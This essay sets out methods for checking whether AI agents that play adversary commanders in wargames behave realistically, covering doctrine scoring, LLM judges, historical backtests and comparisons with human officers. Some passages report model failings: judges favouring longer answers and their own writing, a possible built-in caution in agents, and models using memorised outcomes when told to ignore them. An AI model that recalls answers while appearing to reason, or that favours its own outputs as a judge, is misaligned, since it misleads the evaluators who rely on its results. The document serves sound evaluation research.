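The commander can't withdraw, because army headquarters ordered the crossing and only army headquarters can cancel it. The checker can't yet judge a shift to the northern site, because the banks there are too steep for swimming vehicles and the situation report has no information on whether the bridging equipment survived. The checker should enter "can't tell" and find out whether it did.

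Both orders pass both rules, but pressing on passes five of the six preferences and pausing passes four. Pressing on leads only because of how the checker divided up the doctrine. If crossing from the march and hiding the site were a single preference about surprise, each order would pass four out of five. Splitting the preference about fire into two, one on the defenders and one on their artillery, would also produce a tie, at five out of seven.

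The count also gives every preference equal weight, but Red's commanders evidently don't, since they paused in six out of ten similar positions. Russian doctrine also allows either choice. Grau (2019), in *Russian Deliberate River Crossings*, explains that a force crossing against a strong defence normally attacks from the march, but may close up to the bank and prepare if the first attack fails or the situation demands it. Blue's staff therefore can't use doctrine to work out how likely an assault before dark is, which is what they wanted to know.

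The last step is to record how the decision departs from doctrine. The order to pause does so in two ways. It halts the brigade on the near bank, and two hours of shelling give away the site. The agent may have paused because of the 30% losses, because its profile includes an instruction to preserve the corps, or because the underlying model tends toward caution in any role. The doctrinal statements may also be too strict for a brigade in this condition. The record should list the departures and these possible explanations, with the explanations labeled as guesses at this stage, because a score of "4 out of 6" alone would show neither.

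### When armies don't follow their doctrine

Russia's assault on Kyiv in February 2022 is a well-documented case of an army fighting differently from its manuals. Under Russian doctrine, staffs at every level of command calculate the "correlation of forces and means", a comparison of the two sides' combat power. Reynolds and Matthews (2023), in *Russian Doctrinal Changes and Deviations in the Battle for Kyiv*, report that Russia did not use this comparison. About 150,000 Russian personnel invaded a country with 250,000 soldiers, although the usual guide of three attackers for each defender would have required 750,000. National totals are a crude measure because an attacker can concentrate its forces in one sector, but the Russians also failed to mass their artillery fire and never won control of the air.

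Reynolds and Matthews give several reasons. Russia's leaders seem to have expected Ukrainians to surrender without a fight. Calling the invasion a "special military operation" meant no mobilisation. Critics they cite blame corruption for weakening the army's reforms. After heavy losses among officers, battalions had to rely on higher headquarters for artillery support. *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, adds logistical problems and low combat readiness.

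Some of these departures came from mistaken beliefs and others from inability, and an AI-played commander would need different information to reproduce each. Its profile would have to include the mistaken belief, while the situation report or the game's rules would have to impose the inability, such as a shortage of trained officers. Without either, an agent playing Russia in February 2022 might well have done the calculation, asked for more troops and passed a doctrine check, but failed to reproduce the decision Russia actually made.

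Treating the way Russia fought at Kyiv as its new doctrine would be just as risky. Reynolds and Matthews caution against assuming that Russia would repeat these mistakes against NATO, since it would probably plan differently for such a war and is learning from the war in Ukraine.

The Siverskyi Donets crossing is closer to the Red commander's problem. *Russian River Crossing Failure During the Battle of the Siverskyi Donets* (Kindy, 2025) compares the actions of the Russian 74th Motorized Rifle Brigade on 8 May 2022 with its doctrine. The brigade followed doctrine in choosing a bend in the river with gentle slopes on both sides, preparing its equipment and using smoke. But it staged no activity at other sites to divide the defenders, brought no artillery forward to suppress them, had no air strikes, provided no air defence for the bridge, and crossed at a single point. The Ukrainians let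 vehicles build up on their side for twenty minutes, then opened fire. Estimates of Russian losses range from 50 to 70 vehicles and from 300 to 1,000 dead.

Following doctrine contributed to the damage, because the Ukrainians knew what kind of site Russian manuals recommend and could work out where the bridge would go.

Kindy relies heavily on one Ukrainian engineer's account and on photographs, so some Russian preparations may have gone unrecorded. Kindy suggests that the brigade may have left out so much because its commanders hoped for surprise, lacked resources, were under pressure from above to show progress, or were overconfident. The U.S. Army's *Failing to Consider Protection in Large-Scale Combat Operations* suggests instead that the Russians apparently misjudged the river as suitable for an unopposed crossing. If so, they may have been following their doctrine for an unopposed crossing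 when the crossing was in fact opposed. A checker should therefore score an agent's order against the situation the agent was told about, and record separately whether that information was true.

Manuals also go out of date. *Russian Tactics* was published in the middle of a war, and its introduction says that Russia's losses make it too early to assess how any Russian unit will be organised and equipped over the next five to ten years. The U.S. Army's *How Russia Fights in Large-Scale Combat Operations* builds on the manual by assessing how Russia is likely to fight over the next decade. A checker should record which edition each statement comes from and stop using statements that later evidence contradicts.

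Deception is harder to detect. An army knows its enemies read its manuals, and if it keeps its real regulations secret, it can publish misleading ones for foreign readers. It can't easily do this on a large scale, because it still has to teach its own officers its real methods, and their exercises will show what they learned. A published method that never appears in Red's exercises should count for little in the score.

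### Using a second language model as the judge

Fifty runs of the river decision, each scored on eight statements, require 400 verdicts. A second language model could do the scoring, but its verdicts may be biased. Earlier studies reviewed by Epstein found that language models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers and their own writing, and that the sequence in which they see the answers can change the verdict. In a doctrine check, a long order that recites Red's principles could pass while a terse one with the same content fails. The judge should therefore see only the order, without the agent's stated reasons, and should not be the model that plays Red.

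Clear instructions don't remove the problem. Epstein told two judges to start from a difficulty set by the rules and adjust it if the player's argument justified a change. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the starting difficulty in 92.9% of rulings, and Opus 5 kept it in 16.4%. Judges on a panel also never gave a confidence under 0.4, the threshold for "not sure". The lowest in their 1,511 rulings was 0.56. This matters at the river, where the correct verdict on the northern site is "can't tell". Software rather than the judge should enter that verdict whenever the situation report lacks the necessary fact.

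Epstein argues that evaluators should borrow from wargame adjudication and decide how much freedom the judge has before choosing a model. In a doctrine check, the written statements could set a provisional verdict, which the judge could change only by giving a reason. Judges anchored to rules in this way contradicted themselves far less often than judges who ruled freely. If Epstein's rates held for doctrine checks, judging fifty decisions a second time would change about two or three verdicts with an anchored judge and seven or eight with an unanchored one.

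Another borrowed practice is to separate bookkeeping from judgement. Software checks everything that can be looked up, and the evaluator reports how much of the score depends on the judge. At the river, software can confirm that the order schedules fire before the crossing, names three crossing points and assigns air defence. The judge has to decide whether the defenders get warning of the site. That is only one preference in six, but pressing on leads pausing by only one preference, so the two orders tie if the judge decides that smoke would hide the site during the bombardment. Epstein recommends publishing how many rulings each conclusion rests on, which is one in this case.

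The same recommendation covers the judge's exact model and settings, the rubric's wording, how often the judge contradicts itself, and the results of a human audit. Wargame handbooks also suggest recording the reason for each ruling, rotating adjudicators and using panels. Not all of this advice carried over. Epstein expected a panel to disagree most on the least reliable rulings, but the correlation between its disagreement and whether the outcome changed was just 0.02.

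Epstein measured how consistent the judges were, not how accurate, and did not test them on doctrine. A specialist on Red should score a sample of the orders without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the specialist and the judge often disagree on a statement, humans should go back to scoring it.

### The 85 percent "historical realism" figure

*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) describes two models for military planning. One of them, SANDKASTEN-I, runs wargames and plays the opposing force. The paper gives a single figure for how realistically it plays the enemy, "85 percent historical realism". This figure is not the percentage of its decisions that were correct.

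The paper's description of its model defines realism "against known adversary doctrine", but its results measure realism by comparing the model's actions with "actual adversary behavior" in 50 historical scenarios. These two standards can differ widely. An agent that followed Russian doctrine at Kyiv would not match Russia's actual behavior, because Russia did not follow its doctrine there.

The comparison uses Smith-Waterman alignment, a method from biology for finding similar stretches in two DNA or protein sequences. It adds points for matches, subtracts points for mismatches and gaps, and reports the best-matching stretch. Suppose the real commander's actions were *reconnoitre, shell, cross, secure the bank, advance*, and the agent's were *reconnoitre, cross, secure the bank, advance*. The agent skipped the shelling, which was the one decision in question. With one point for a match and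 one off for a gap, the score is 4 − 1 = 3. Dividing by the highest possible score for the longer sequence gives 3/5, or 0.60. With two points for a match and the same gap penalty, dividing by the highest possible score for the shorter sequence gives the same actions 7/8, or about 0.88.

Imanov and colleagues don't report which settings they used, how they turned a war into a sequence of actions, or what an ordinary language model would have scored. They list results for only five conflicts, from 0.79 for Desert Storm to 0.91 for the Iraq insurgency, and the average of those five is also 0.85. They also give an "82% match rate" without explaining how it differs from that average. The matched tactics are broad. For the Korean War they are "human wave, infiltration", which an agent could match while getting most individual decisions wrong.

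Readers can't check the figure because Imanov and colleagues withhold the model's weights and its classified training data, and the paper doesn't include the scenarios or the coded actions. At least some of this need not be secret, since the Korean War is public history. Publishing the two sequences for that war, along with the scoring settings, would let anyone recalculate its result.

The paper also reports 91% precision for its other model on doctrinal consistency, meaning consistency with 336 NATO, American and allied publications. Imanov and colleagues acknowledge that Western doctrine is heavily overrepresented in the training data, which could produce poor strategies against non-Western adversaries. A model trained on that material might play Red as a competent NATO officer would, and a high score for consistency with NATO's manuals would not reveal the mistake.

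## Checking a decision against the adversary's past behaviour

When doctrine allows both pressing on and pausing, the past choices of Red's commanders at other defended rivers are better evidence of which is more likely. A checker can use this evidence in a backtest, which gives the agent a past situation and compares its choice with the real commander's. Backtesting requires a carefully coded list of past decisions. A language model may also have read how each case turned out, a problem that older wargame software didn't have.

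### Building the reference record

The reference record is the coded set of an adversary's real past decisions. The checker should write down a rule for which cases belong before looking at what the commanders chose. For the river, the rule might admit every occasion since 1990 on which a Red corps or division had orders to cross an enemy-defended river. Someone who picks cases from memory will pick famous ones, and famous crossings are mostly assaults. Searching histories for "river assaults" also overrepresents assaults, because it misses every commander who reached the bank and waited.

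For each case, the checker describes the situation using only what the commander knew at the time. A historian may know that the defenders were nearly out of shells, but the commander probably didn't. Orders, war diaries and messages from before the decision are safer sources than later accounts, and the checker should mark anything these sources leave out as unknown.

The wording of the description can also affect the agent's decision. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight language models played the parties to a dispute over Greenland, and all eight became more escalatory when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Someone who knows that a crossing ended in an assault may describe it in a way that makes the agent more likely to choose one. It helps if one person collects the documents from before the decision and another, who doesn't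 know the outcome, writes the description.

The checker then codes which options the commander had and which one the commander ordered. What happened afterwards doesn't change the code. If a general ordered an immediate assault but the brigade waited on the bank for three hours because its boats were late, the checker still codes the choice as pressing on.

Two people should code every case separately and compare their answers, because even trained coders often disagree. For *Introducing ICBe* (Douglass, Scherer and colleagues, 2024), experts and novices coded the events in 471 written accounts of international crises, sentence by sentence. Novices matched other coders on 31% of labels and experts on 65%. Agreement rose to 73% after a screening procedure removed labels with too little support. The coders had low confidence in a fifth of the sentences, usually because the categories didn't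 fit the text or the text left too much out. Some disagreements were only about framing, since one coder may record a threat to do something where another records a promise not to do it. Coders also agreed more on broad categories than on fine ones, which is a reason to keep the river record to five options. If two coders agree on 80% of Red's past choices, an agent shouldn't be expected to match the record much more often than that.

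A language model can help with the coding. *What is Escalation?* (2024) kept a detail if two experts reported it, or if one expert and a language model did, and produced 15,487 coded events, compared with 9,358 from human experts alone. The coding model, like the judge in a doctrine check, should not be the model that plays Red, because if it makes the same mistake in both roles, Red's decision will wrongly appear to match the adversary's past behaviour.

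Finally, the checker keeps some cases out of the adversary profile because, as with doctrine, material in the profile can't also serve as a fair test. If the rule finds eighteen wartime crossings, for example, the profile writers get six, chosen at random, and the checker holds the other twelve until the agent is finished. If the builders see a score on those twelve, adjust the profile and try again, the twelve gradually stop being a fair test.

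### The International Crisis Behavior dataset

If the agent plays a head of government, much of the coding already exists. The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) Project began in 1975 because researchers had little systematic knowledge of how states behave in crises, according to its *Project Info* page. Its *Version 16* covers 512 international crises from 1918 to 2021, with 1,131 entries for individual states in those crises.

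*International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, a codebook by Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003), defines a state as in crisis when its highest leaders see a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a high probability of fighting. For each state, coders record the event that triggered the crisis and the date the leaders became aware of it, which they take from diaries, memoirs and speeches. They also put the state's "major response" into one of nine categories, which include doing nothing, a verbal act, economic measures and a violent military act. For the United States in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the major response was the naval quarantine of Cuba.

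A checker could therefore collect every crisis that one state has faced under its present system of government, show the agent what triggered each one, and compare the agent's response with the state's coded response. This would be a reasonable first test of an AI-played president, but it has several limits.

The most serious limitation is that the dataset records only one major response per state in each crisis. Thirteen days of choices in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 become a single entry, so the dataset can't be used to check whether an agent would have decided correctly on the eleventh day. The categories are also broad. A border clash and a full-scale war both count as violent military acts, and a declaration of war is in the same category as military manoeuvres. The variables record what a state did but not the options its leaders rejected.

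The dataset also doesn't cover the general at the river, because Brecher and Wilkenfeld define decision makers as political leaders and explicitly exclude military officers.

The project keeps "near crises" in a separate dataset, so an agent tested only on the main one faces only situations that became full crises. The coding also changes between versions, so a checker should note which version the test used. In 2003 the project advised users to delete older copies because corrections would occasionally change individual cases substantially, and Version 16 revises earlier crises again.

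The ICBe data from Douglass and colleagues cover the same crises in more detail, dividing them into 18,783 events and separating military from civilian actors. *Behavioral Correlates of War, 1816-1979* (Leng 2006) records 45 crises action by action. None of these sources is a perfect standard for checking a decision because, as Douglass and colleagues point out, there is no "genuine ground truth" about what happened in history, only the texts that survive.

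### Scoring the river decision

Blue wrote that it expected Red to pause in six cases out of ten. Suppose that figure came from Red's peacetime exercises, and the checker can now compare it with the twelve wartime crossings. The checker also runs the agent twenty times on the river decision.

| Choice | Red's 12 past cases | The agent's 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Press on | 7 (58%) | 3 (15%) |
| Pause for artillery | 3 (25%) | 14 (70%) |
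| Shift to another site | 2 (17%) | 3 (15%) |
| Ask for reinforcements | 0 | 0 |
| Withdraw | 0 | 0 |

The agent behaves much more like Red does in exercises than in war. Blue wants to know about a war, so the wartime figures should replace the old ones in the written statement, with a dated note explaining why.

The simplest score is exact match, the share of the agent's choices that match the adversary's real ones. A randomly chosen run matches a randomly chosen past case 29% of the time. As a baseline, an agent that ignored the situation and always pressed on would match 58% of the time.

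Exact match treats every error as equally bad. But if the real commander pressed on, an agent that withdraws is further off than one that shifts to another site. A checker can account for this by putting the options on a scale from cautious to bold, such as withdraw (1), ask for reinforcements (2), pause (3), shift (4) and press on (5). Red's past choices average 4.33 and the agent's 3.45, so the agent is 0.88 steps too cautious. But the order is a judgement. Someone who thinks shifting is bolder than pressing on would swap those two, and the gap would shrink to 0.47, so the checker has to settle the order before seeing any results.

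Total variation also measures the difference between the two sets of percentages. It is half the sum of the differences between them, ignoring signs. Here that is half of 0.433 + 0.45 + 0.017, or 0.45, so 45% of the agent's runs, nine of the twenty, would have to change for its frequencies to match Red's.

The log score uses the probability that the agent gave to what really happened. The checker takes the natural logarithm of that probability for each case and averages the results. Scores are zero or below, and closer to zero is better. The agent pressed on in 15% of its runs, so each of Red's seven assaults contributes the logarithm of 0.15, and the pauses and shifts work the same way:

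(7 × ln 0.15 + 3 × ln 0.70 + 2 × ln 0.15) ÷ 12 = −1.51

Guessing evenly among the five options would score the logarithm of 0.2, or −1.61. The agent does only slightly better than this, and only because it never withdraws or asks for reinforcements. Guessing evenly among the three options that Red actually used would score −1.10, well above the agent's score. An agent whose frequencies matched the record exactly would score −0.96.

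An agent gets a very poor log score if it treats something as impossible and that thing then happens. If none of the twenty runs had been a shift, the agent would have given Red's two shifts a probability of zero, and its score would have been minus infinity. Twenty runs are too few to justify a probability of zero. A common remedy is to add one to the count for every option before calculating the probabilities, and the checker should decide on this in advance too.

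This method is a shortcut because it compares one new decision with twelve old ones as if the old ones were identical. In a full backtest, the agent plays each of the twelve crossings many times, and the checker scores it against what the commander did at that crossing. The extra work is worthwhile because an agent can match the overall frequencies while misjudging individual cases.

An example from outside the military shows how easily this happens. Jansen and Pehlke (2025), in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, had language models judge 102 investment proposals that members of an online organisation had already voted on. The members approved 70. One model, GPT-4-mini, approved 76, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two. Yet the model disagreed with the members on 34 proposals and matched their decision on 68, while approving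 every proposal would have matched it on 70.

### What twelve cases can show

Red pressed on in seven of twelve cases, or 58%, but twelve cases are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of this uncertainty, runs from about 32% to 81%. Running the agent a thousand times would give a more precise estimate of how often the agent presses on, but the estimate for Red would still be based on twelve cases.

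The checker can still report from this record that the agent is probably too cautious, but not by how much. If Red and the agent really pressed on equally often, a gap as wide as 7 in 12 against 3 in 20 would appear only about twice in a hundred tries. Tuning the agent to press on in exactly 58% of its runs would be a mistake, because the record isn't that precise.

These calculations also assume that the twelve cases are independent. If five of the crossings come from one campaign under one army commander, they partly reflect that commander's habits, so the real uncertainty is greater. Red may also have learned from the earlier crossings. If most of the seven assaults failed, the next commander has good reason to wait for the guns.

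The checker could perhaps raise the number of cases to forty by loosening the rule to include crossings by brigades or by allies that Red trained. But a brigade commander has different guns and different superiors, so the larger record would measure something slightly different. Scoring the agent on both the narrow and the wide record is sensible, and the result is more trustworthy if the two scores agree. If they don't, the checker may learn more by putting people in the commander's place than by searching further through history.

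### When the model already knows what happened

A language model that has read about a battle can repeat what the commander did without representing how that commander decides. This can inflate its score in a full backtest on the twelve past crossings, but not in the twenty runs of the river decision, because no account of that decision exists for it to repeat.

Most research on the problem comes from economics and forecasting, where people test models on past events for the same reasons. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that models could recall exact economic and financial figures from before their knowledge cutoff, the date when their training data end. They argue that once a model has seen the real outcome, nobody can tell from a correct answer whether it used skill or memory. Even if a test finds no sign of memory, the model may still have memorized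 the outcome, because any test reveals only part of what it has stored.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore what its training data contains about the outcome, but this works badly. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions about real events, some of which ended before the models' training data did and some after. The models did much better on the earlier events. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 removed 48% of that advantage. In politics and geopolitics, the subjects closest to wargaming, it removed only 33%, compared with 91% in business.

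Li and colleagues tested whether later events were simply harder to predict. They used questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell after GPT-5.1's training cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. They scored answers by squared error, where lower is better and always answering "50%" scores 0.25. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model could have seen, so DeepSeek's advantage very likely came from memory. A checker can copy this test by giving the same battle and the same profile to two models with different cutoffs.

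You won't catch the problem by reading the agent's reasons. The models trained to reason kept a larger unfair advantage than the others, even though almost 99% of their written reasoning did not mention later events.

A more useful first step is to ask the model directly what it remembers. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) asked a model whether Amazon's investment spending rose or fell in the third quarter of 2020, giving it no other information and allowing "unknown" as an answer. The model gave a probability of about 0.97 that spending rose. This kind of confident recall fell sharply for dates after the training cutoff. For the river record, the checker would give the model only the place and date of each crossing and ask what the commander ordered. If the model answers correctly for five of the twelve crossings, the checker should report the backtest score on the other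 seven separately.

Designers of military simulations have often disguised the events they simulate. *BattleAgent* (2024), which replays historical battles, hides the dates and the names of countries, leaders and places, and states that this ensures the model uses only the information in its prompt. The evidence doesn't support this claim. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models worked out hidden names and dates from very little context. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) describes the research as divided, with one study finding that hiding company names in news headlines can work and others disagreeing. A battle described in enough detail to command contains many more clues than a headline. For example, an army that loses a battalion while bridging a river at a bend in May 2022 is easy to identify even if its name is hidden.

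*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that replacing country names with colours made no significant difference to how much most models' answers varied between runs. It did not test whether the models recognised the countries.

Disguise can also remove information that the decision depends on. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) points out that the same company announcement can be bad news from a struggling retailer and good news from a profitable technology firm. This is a bigger problem for an AI-played commander, because who the adversary is matters more than almost anything else. If the checker hides that the army is Red's, the agent can't use what it knows about Red. A compromise is to disguise the battle but keep the profile's description of how Red fights, though a detailed profile may also reveal the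 answer.

Changing the facts of the historical case is a stronger test. If the checker only renames the river or slightly changes the number of vehicles, the agent's decision should stay the same, and the real commander's choice is still a fair answer. The checker can also make a change that should matter a great deal, such as removing the defenders who held the far bank. An agent that still orders two hours of shelling, as the real commander did, is either remembering the battle or not paying attention to the situation. The checker can't score the agent's decision against history after this second kind of change, because nobody knows what the real commander would have done.

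Another option is to test the model on events it recalls poorly. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests finding such events by questioning the model, although it proposes using them for training rather than testing. Minor crossings in little-known campaigns would suit a river record well, provided that enough documents survive to code the crossings.

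The safest test cases are events that happened after the model's training data ends. Lopez-Lira and colleagues saw no recall of such events. But Li and colleagues note that the most capable models tend to have the latest cutoffs, which leaves the fewest usable events. A new version of the agent's model may also have memorised events that were safe to use last year. The checker must also switch off the agent's web search, or the agent can look up the result.

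Recording the agent's choice before the event is better still. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this with economic statistics, collecting the models' estimates before the official figures come out. Whenever a real Red force approaches a defended river, a military staff could run the agent at once and seal its answer. It might take years to collect twelve cases this way, but the agent could not have got any of them right by remembering what happened.

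Some researchers instead train models only on text from before a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a separate model for each year. Its 2020 model gets steadily worse at predicting company news from after that year, as expected if its training data contains no later text. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* calls this approach secure but expensive, and it works only with documents that have reliable dates. These models are also trained on much less text than the models used to play commanders, so a good result for a dated model would not validate the agent the staff intends to use.

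### Replaying crises with a known ending

Researchers have tested AI-played leaders most visibly by replaying famous crises, where the risk of memory is greatest.

In an early study using models now long out of date, Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, had language models play countries on the eve of both world wars and in ancient China. They disguised the countries and slightly altered the facts to discourage recall, and ran each setting seven times. A world war broke out in every run, but the decisions matched history less well. With GPT-4 in the First World War setting, Britain and Germany went to war with each other in only one of the seven runs.

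The scores also had weak baselines. GPT-4 got 92% for predicting which countries would mobilise, but seven of the eight did, so predicting that all of them would mobilise scores 87.5%. The answer key, which drew on Wikipedia, was supposed to cover the period up to 4 August 1914 but omitted Britain's declaration of war on Germany that day, an error a second coder might well have noticed. A run in which Britain correctly declared war on Germany would therefore have lost marks.

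Two papers from late 2025 replayed the Cuban Missile Crisis. In the first, *From Script to Stage*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a system that writes a script for a simulation and then creates agents to act it out. Two agents played the United States and the Soviet Union over thirteen days. The simulation ended peacefully but with relations still tense, as the real crisis did. Guo and colleagues compared the agents' actions with those of the real leaders, using a list of ten dated events and two automatic measures of similarity in meaning. The similarity scores, out of 100, were 72.5 from GPT-5 mini and 53.5 from Sentence-BERT, an older program for comparing sentences.

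A supervising agent helped the system reach that ending. It checked for departures from the storyline and introduced "correction events" to bring the simulation back. Without this agent, which also vetted the script, the score from GPT-5 mini fell to 51.4. Guo and colleagues also kept adjusting the system's inputs in response to its results, so they had no untouched case to test it on.

The similarity score is hard to interpret. When Guo and colleagues forced the agent playing Kennedy to take a hard line throughout, American and Soviet forces fought limited clashes, which did not happen in 1962. GPT-5 mini gave that version 66.3, compared with 72.5 for the peaceful one. Sentence-BERT gave it 50.9, less than three points below the peaceful version. A measure that changes so little when fighting breaks out can't show whether individual decisions were right. Agents with only simple identity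 labels scored 42.1, so detailed profiles raised the score. But we can't tell how good 72.5 is without knowing what a set of unrelated diplomatic actions would score.

Jansen and Pehlke treated the crisis as a game of up to four moves. At each turn, an agent playing one side proposed up to three actions, which produced a tree of possible crises. Another language model judged how good each ending was for both sides. Ordinary software then worked backwards from the endings to find the path that two rational players would follow. GPT-5 labelled each step on that path as escalating, signalling, de-escalating or waiting, and Jansen and Pehlke compared the labels with a published analysis of the real crisis. In that analysis, the sequence was escalate, signal, de-escalate, de-escalate.

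Of 60 runs, 56 (93%) were labelled as de-escalation overall. Across the shorter and longer runs combined, the first step matched history in only 32 of 60, the second in 24 and the third in 26. All 43 runs that reached a fourth step de-escalated there. Jansen and Pehlke conclude that the system reliably reproduces how the crisis ended, and they attribute the differences in the middle steps to the several ways it could have continued. However, most of the evidence for checking decisions is in those middle steps, where the agents differed from history more often than they matched it.

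The 93% is less persuasive because a simpler explanation could also produce it. An agent that always de-escalates, whoever it is playing, would get the last two steps right every time and score 100% on the overall label. The low match rates in the middle suggest that the models weren't reproducing the history step by step, but they may still have been biased towards the historical ending, or towards peaceful endings in general. The model that judged the endings could have introduced the same bias, even if the player models had no information about the Cuban case.

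Repeating the replay doesn't solve this, because sixty runs of one crisis still cover only one historical case. It would be more informative to pair the Cuban crisis with one that began similarly but ended in war, choosing both by a rule and coding them before running the agent. An agent that simply tends to choose peace would then get the second crisis wrong.

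## Comparing AI players with people who faced the same decision

Past cases are scarce, and nobody can rerun them with one fact changed. A checker can instead give people the agent's briefing and ask them to make the same decision, but the adversary's own officers won't volunteer. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 wargame in which ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. No Russian officials took part, so the organisers asked the attachés and outside specialists on Russia whether ChatGPT's behaviour was plausible.

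Blue's own officers are available for comparison, so the checker can first test the method on an agent that plays a Blue commander. It helps to include an agent that ought to fail, such as one whose profile describes a Blue commander who never waits for artillery. If that agent scores as well as the serious one, the method doesn't separate good agents from bad ones and won't work on Red either. A pass on Blue is weaker evidence about Red than a failure is. It shows that the model can play a commander when the profile is sound, but Red's profile may be wrong, and the model may be less accurate about Red's army.

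### Setting up the comparison

The officers should get the exact text and list of options the agent received. Each should decide alone, before any discussion and without seeing the agent's order. If the agent represents a whole staff, it should be compared with groups of officers working as staffs.

Suppose forty Blue officers each make the river decision as a Blue corps commander, with Blue's equipment and doctrine. Twenty pause for artillery, ten press on, eight shift to the other site and two ask for reinforcements. The 95% interval for the 50% who pause runs from about 35% to 65%. With only twelve officers and the same share pausing, it would run from about 25% to 75%.

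The checker then needs to know how often the officers agree with each other, because an agent can't be expected to match people who don't match one another. Two officers picked at random made the same choice 34% of the time:

(20 × 19 + 10 × 9 + 8 × 7 + 2 × 1) ÷ (40 × 39) = 0.34

An agent can exceed this figure, which is often treated as a ceiling, by being more uniform than people are. With a Blue profile, the agent pauses in 40 of 50 runs, presses on in 5 and shifts in 5. A randomly chosen run matches a randomly chosen officer about 45% of the time, and an agent that always paused would match 50% of the time. The checker should therefore also compare how often the agent and the officers choose each option. The total variation distance between them is 0.30 because the agent picks the officers' most common choice far too often. Chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.13 with samples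 of this size.

For an agent that represents one particular officer, the ceiling on agreement is how often that officer repeats their own choices, as it was for the survey copies in *Twin-2K-500*. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes measuring this by asking the same questions again after two weeks. If an officer repeats 80% of their choices and the agent matches 60% of the officer's choices, the agent reaches 75% of the ceiling. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), agents built from interviews and surveys have reached 86% of people's own consistency on a general social survey.

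### Experts against older models

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with language models in a wargame. The 214 experts, who had military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds, formed 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a confrontation near Taiwan between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. On the first move, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams planned what to do next. The two moves offered 21 actions in all. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now long out of date, played the same game. Each model scripted a discussion among six team members before choosing its actions.

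GPT-3.5 and the experts showed no statistically significant difference in how often they chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, the test could easily miss a gap of 15 percentage points.

On the first move, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. On the second, all three favoured a surge in defence production more than the experts did. Lamparth and colleagues also looked at how one move affected the next, which a checker who examined each move separately would miss. After a de-escalatory first move, the chance of an aggressive second one was 65% for the human teams, 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o.

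The scripted discussions were poor because the simulated players rarely disagreed, even when instructed to. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Longer discussions also led to more aggressive choices.

Lamparth and colleagues then changed the simulated players' backgrounds, including their ages, genders and professions, and found no significant difference in any action. They also found none when they described every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath. If these models had responded the same way to an adversary profile when playing Red, the profile's description of the commander might have had no effect.

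Yet Hogan and Brennen's one-sentence "hawk" and "dove" personas greatly changed how often their border crisis ended in fighting. The results may differ because Hogan and Brennen's system played each leader separately, while Lamparth and colleagues had one model write the dialogue for a whole team. A checker can't assume that either result applies to a different set-up.

Models also do not always err in the same direction. Lamparth and colleagues found that simulated teams could be more aggressive than the experts. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* describes another Taiwan crisis, in which the human players kept escalating while the AI played defensively.

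### Students against newer models

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six more recent models with MBA students at American universities who had taken part in four crisis exercises. The exercises covered the Arctic, the Middle East, US-China rivalry over Taiwan, and a wildfire in the United States. Each group played one government, company or other organisation, and in each round it chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The models received the same reading material and menus. The table shows how often they chose exactly the same action as the students.

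| Model | First round (63 decisions) | Second round (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 3 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Picking at random from a menu of three to six options would match the students' choices 17% to 33% of the time. The best first-round scores are clearly above that, but the second-round scores are hard to tell from guessing.

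As in a backtest, a count of exact matches doesn't distinguish near misses from bad ones. When the students playing the United States chose sanctions on members of the Chinese Communist Party, Gemini's 10% cut in semiconductor exports to China and Grok's 50% cut both counted as misses. Solopova and colleagues therefore also used the instructors' ratings to compare how severe the actions were. The students and all six models chose more severe actions in the second round, though the increase was much sharper for some models than for others.

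Solopova and colleagues suggest that agreement fell because models update their strategies differently from people as a crisis develops. The study's design could also explain the drop. The students discussed the first round's results before choosing again, but under the published prompt, a model chooses for every actor in both rounds at once. The models therefore seem to have made their second-round choices without knowing the results of the first.

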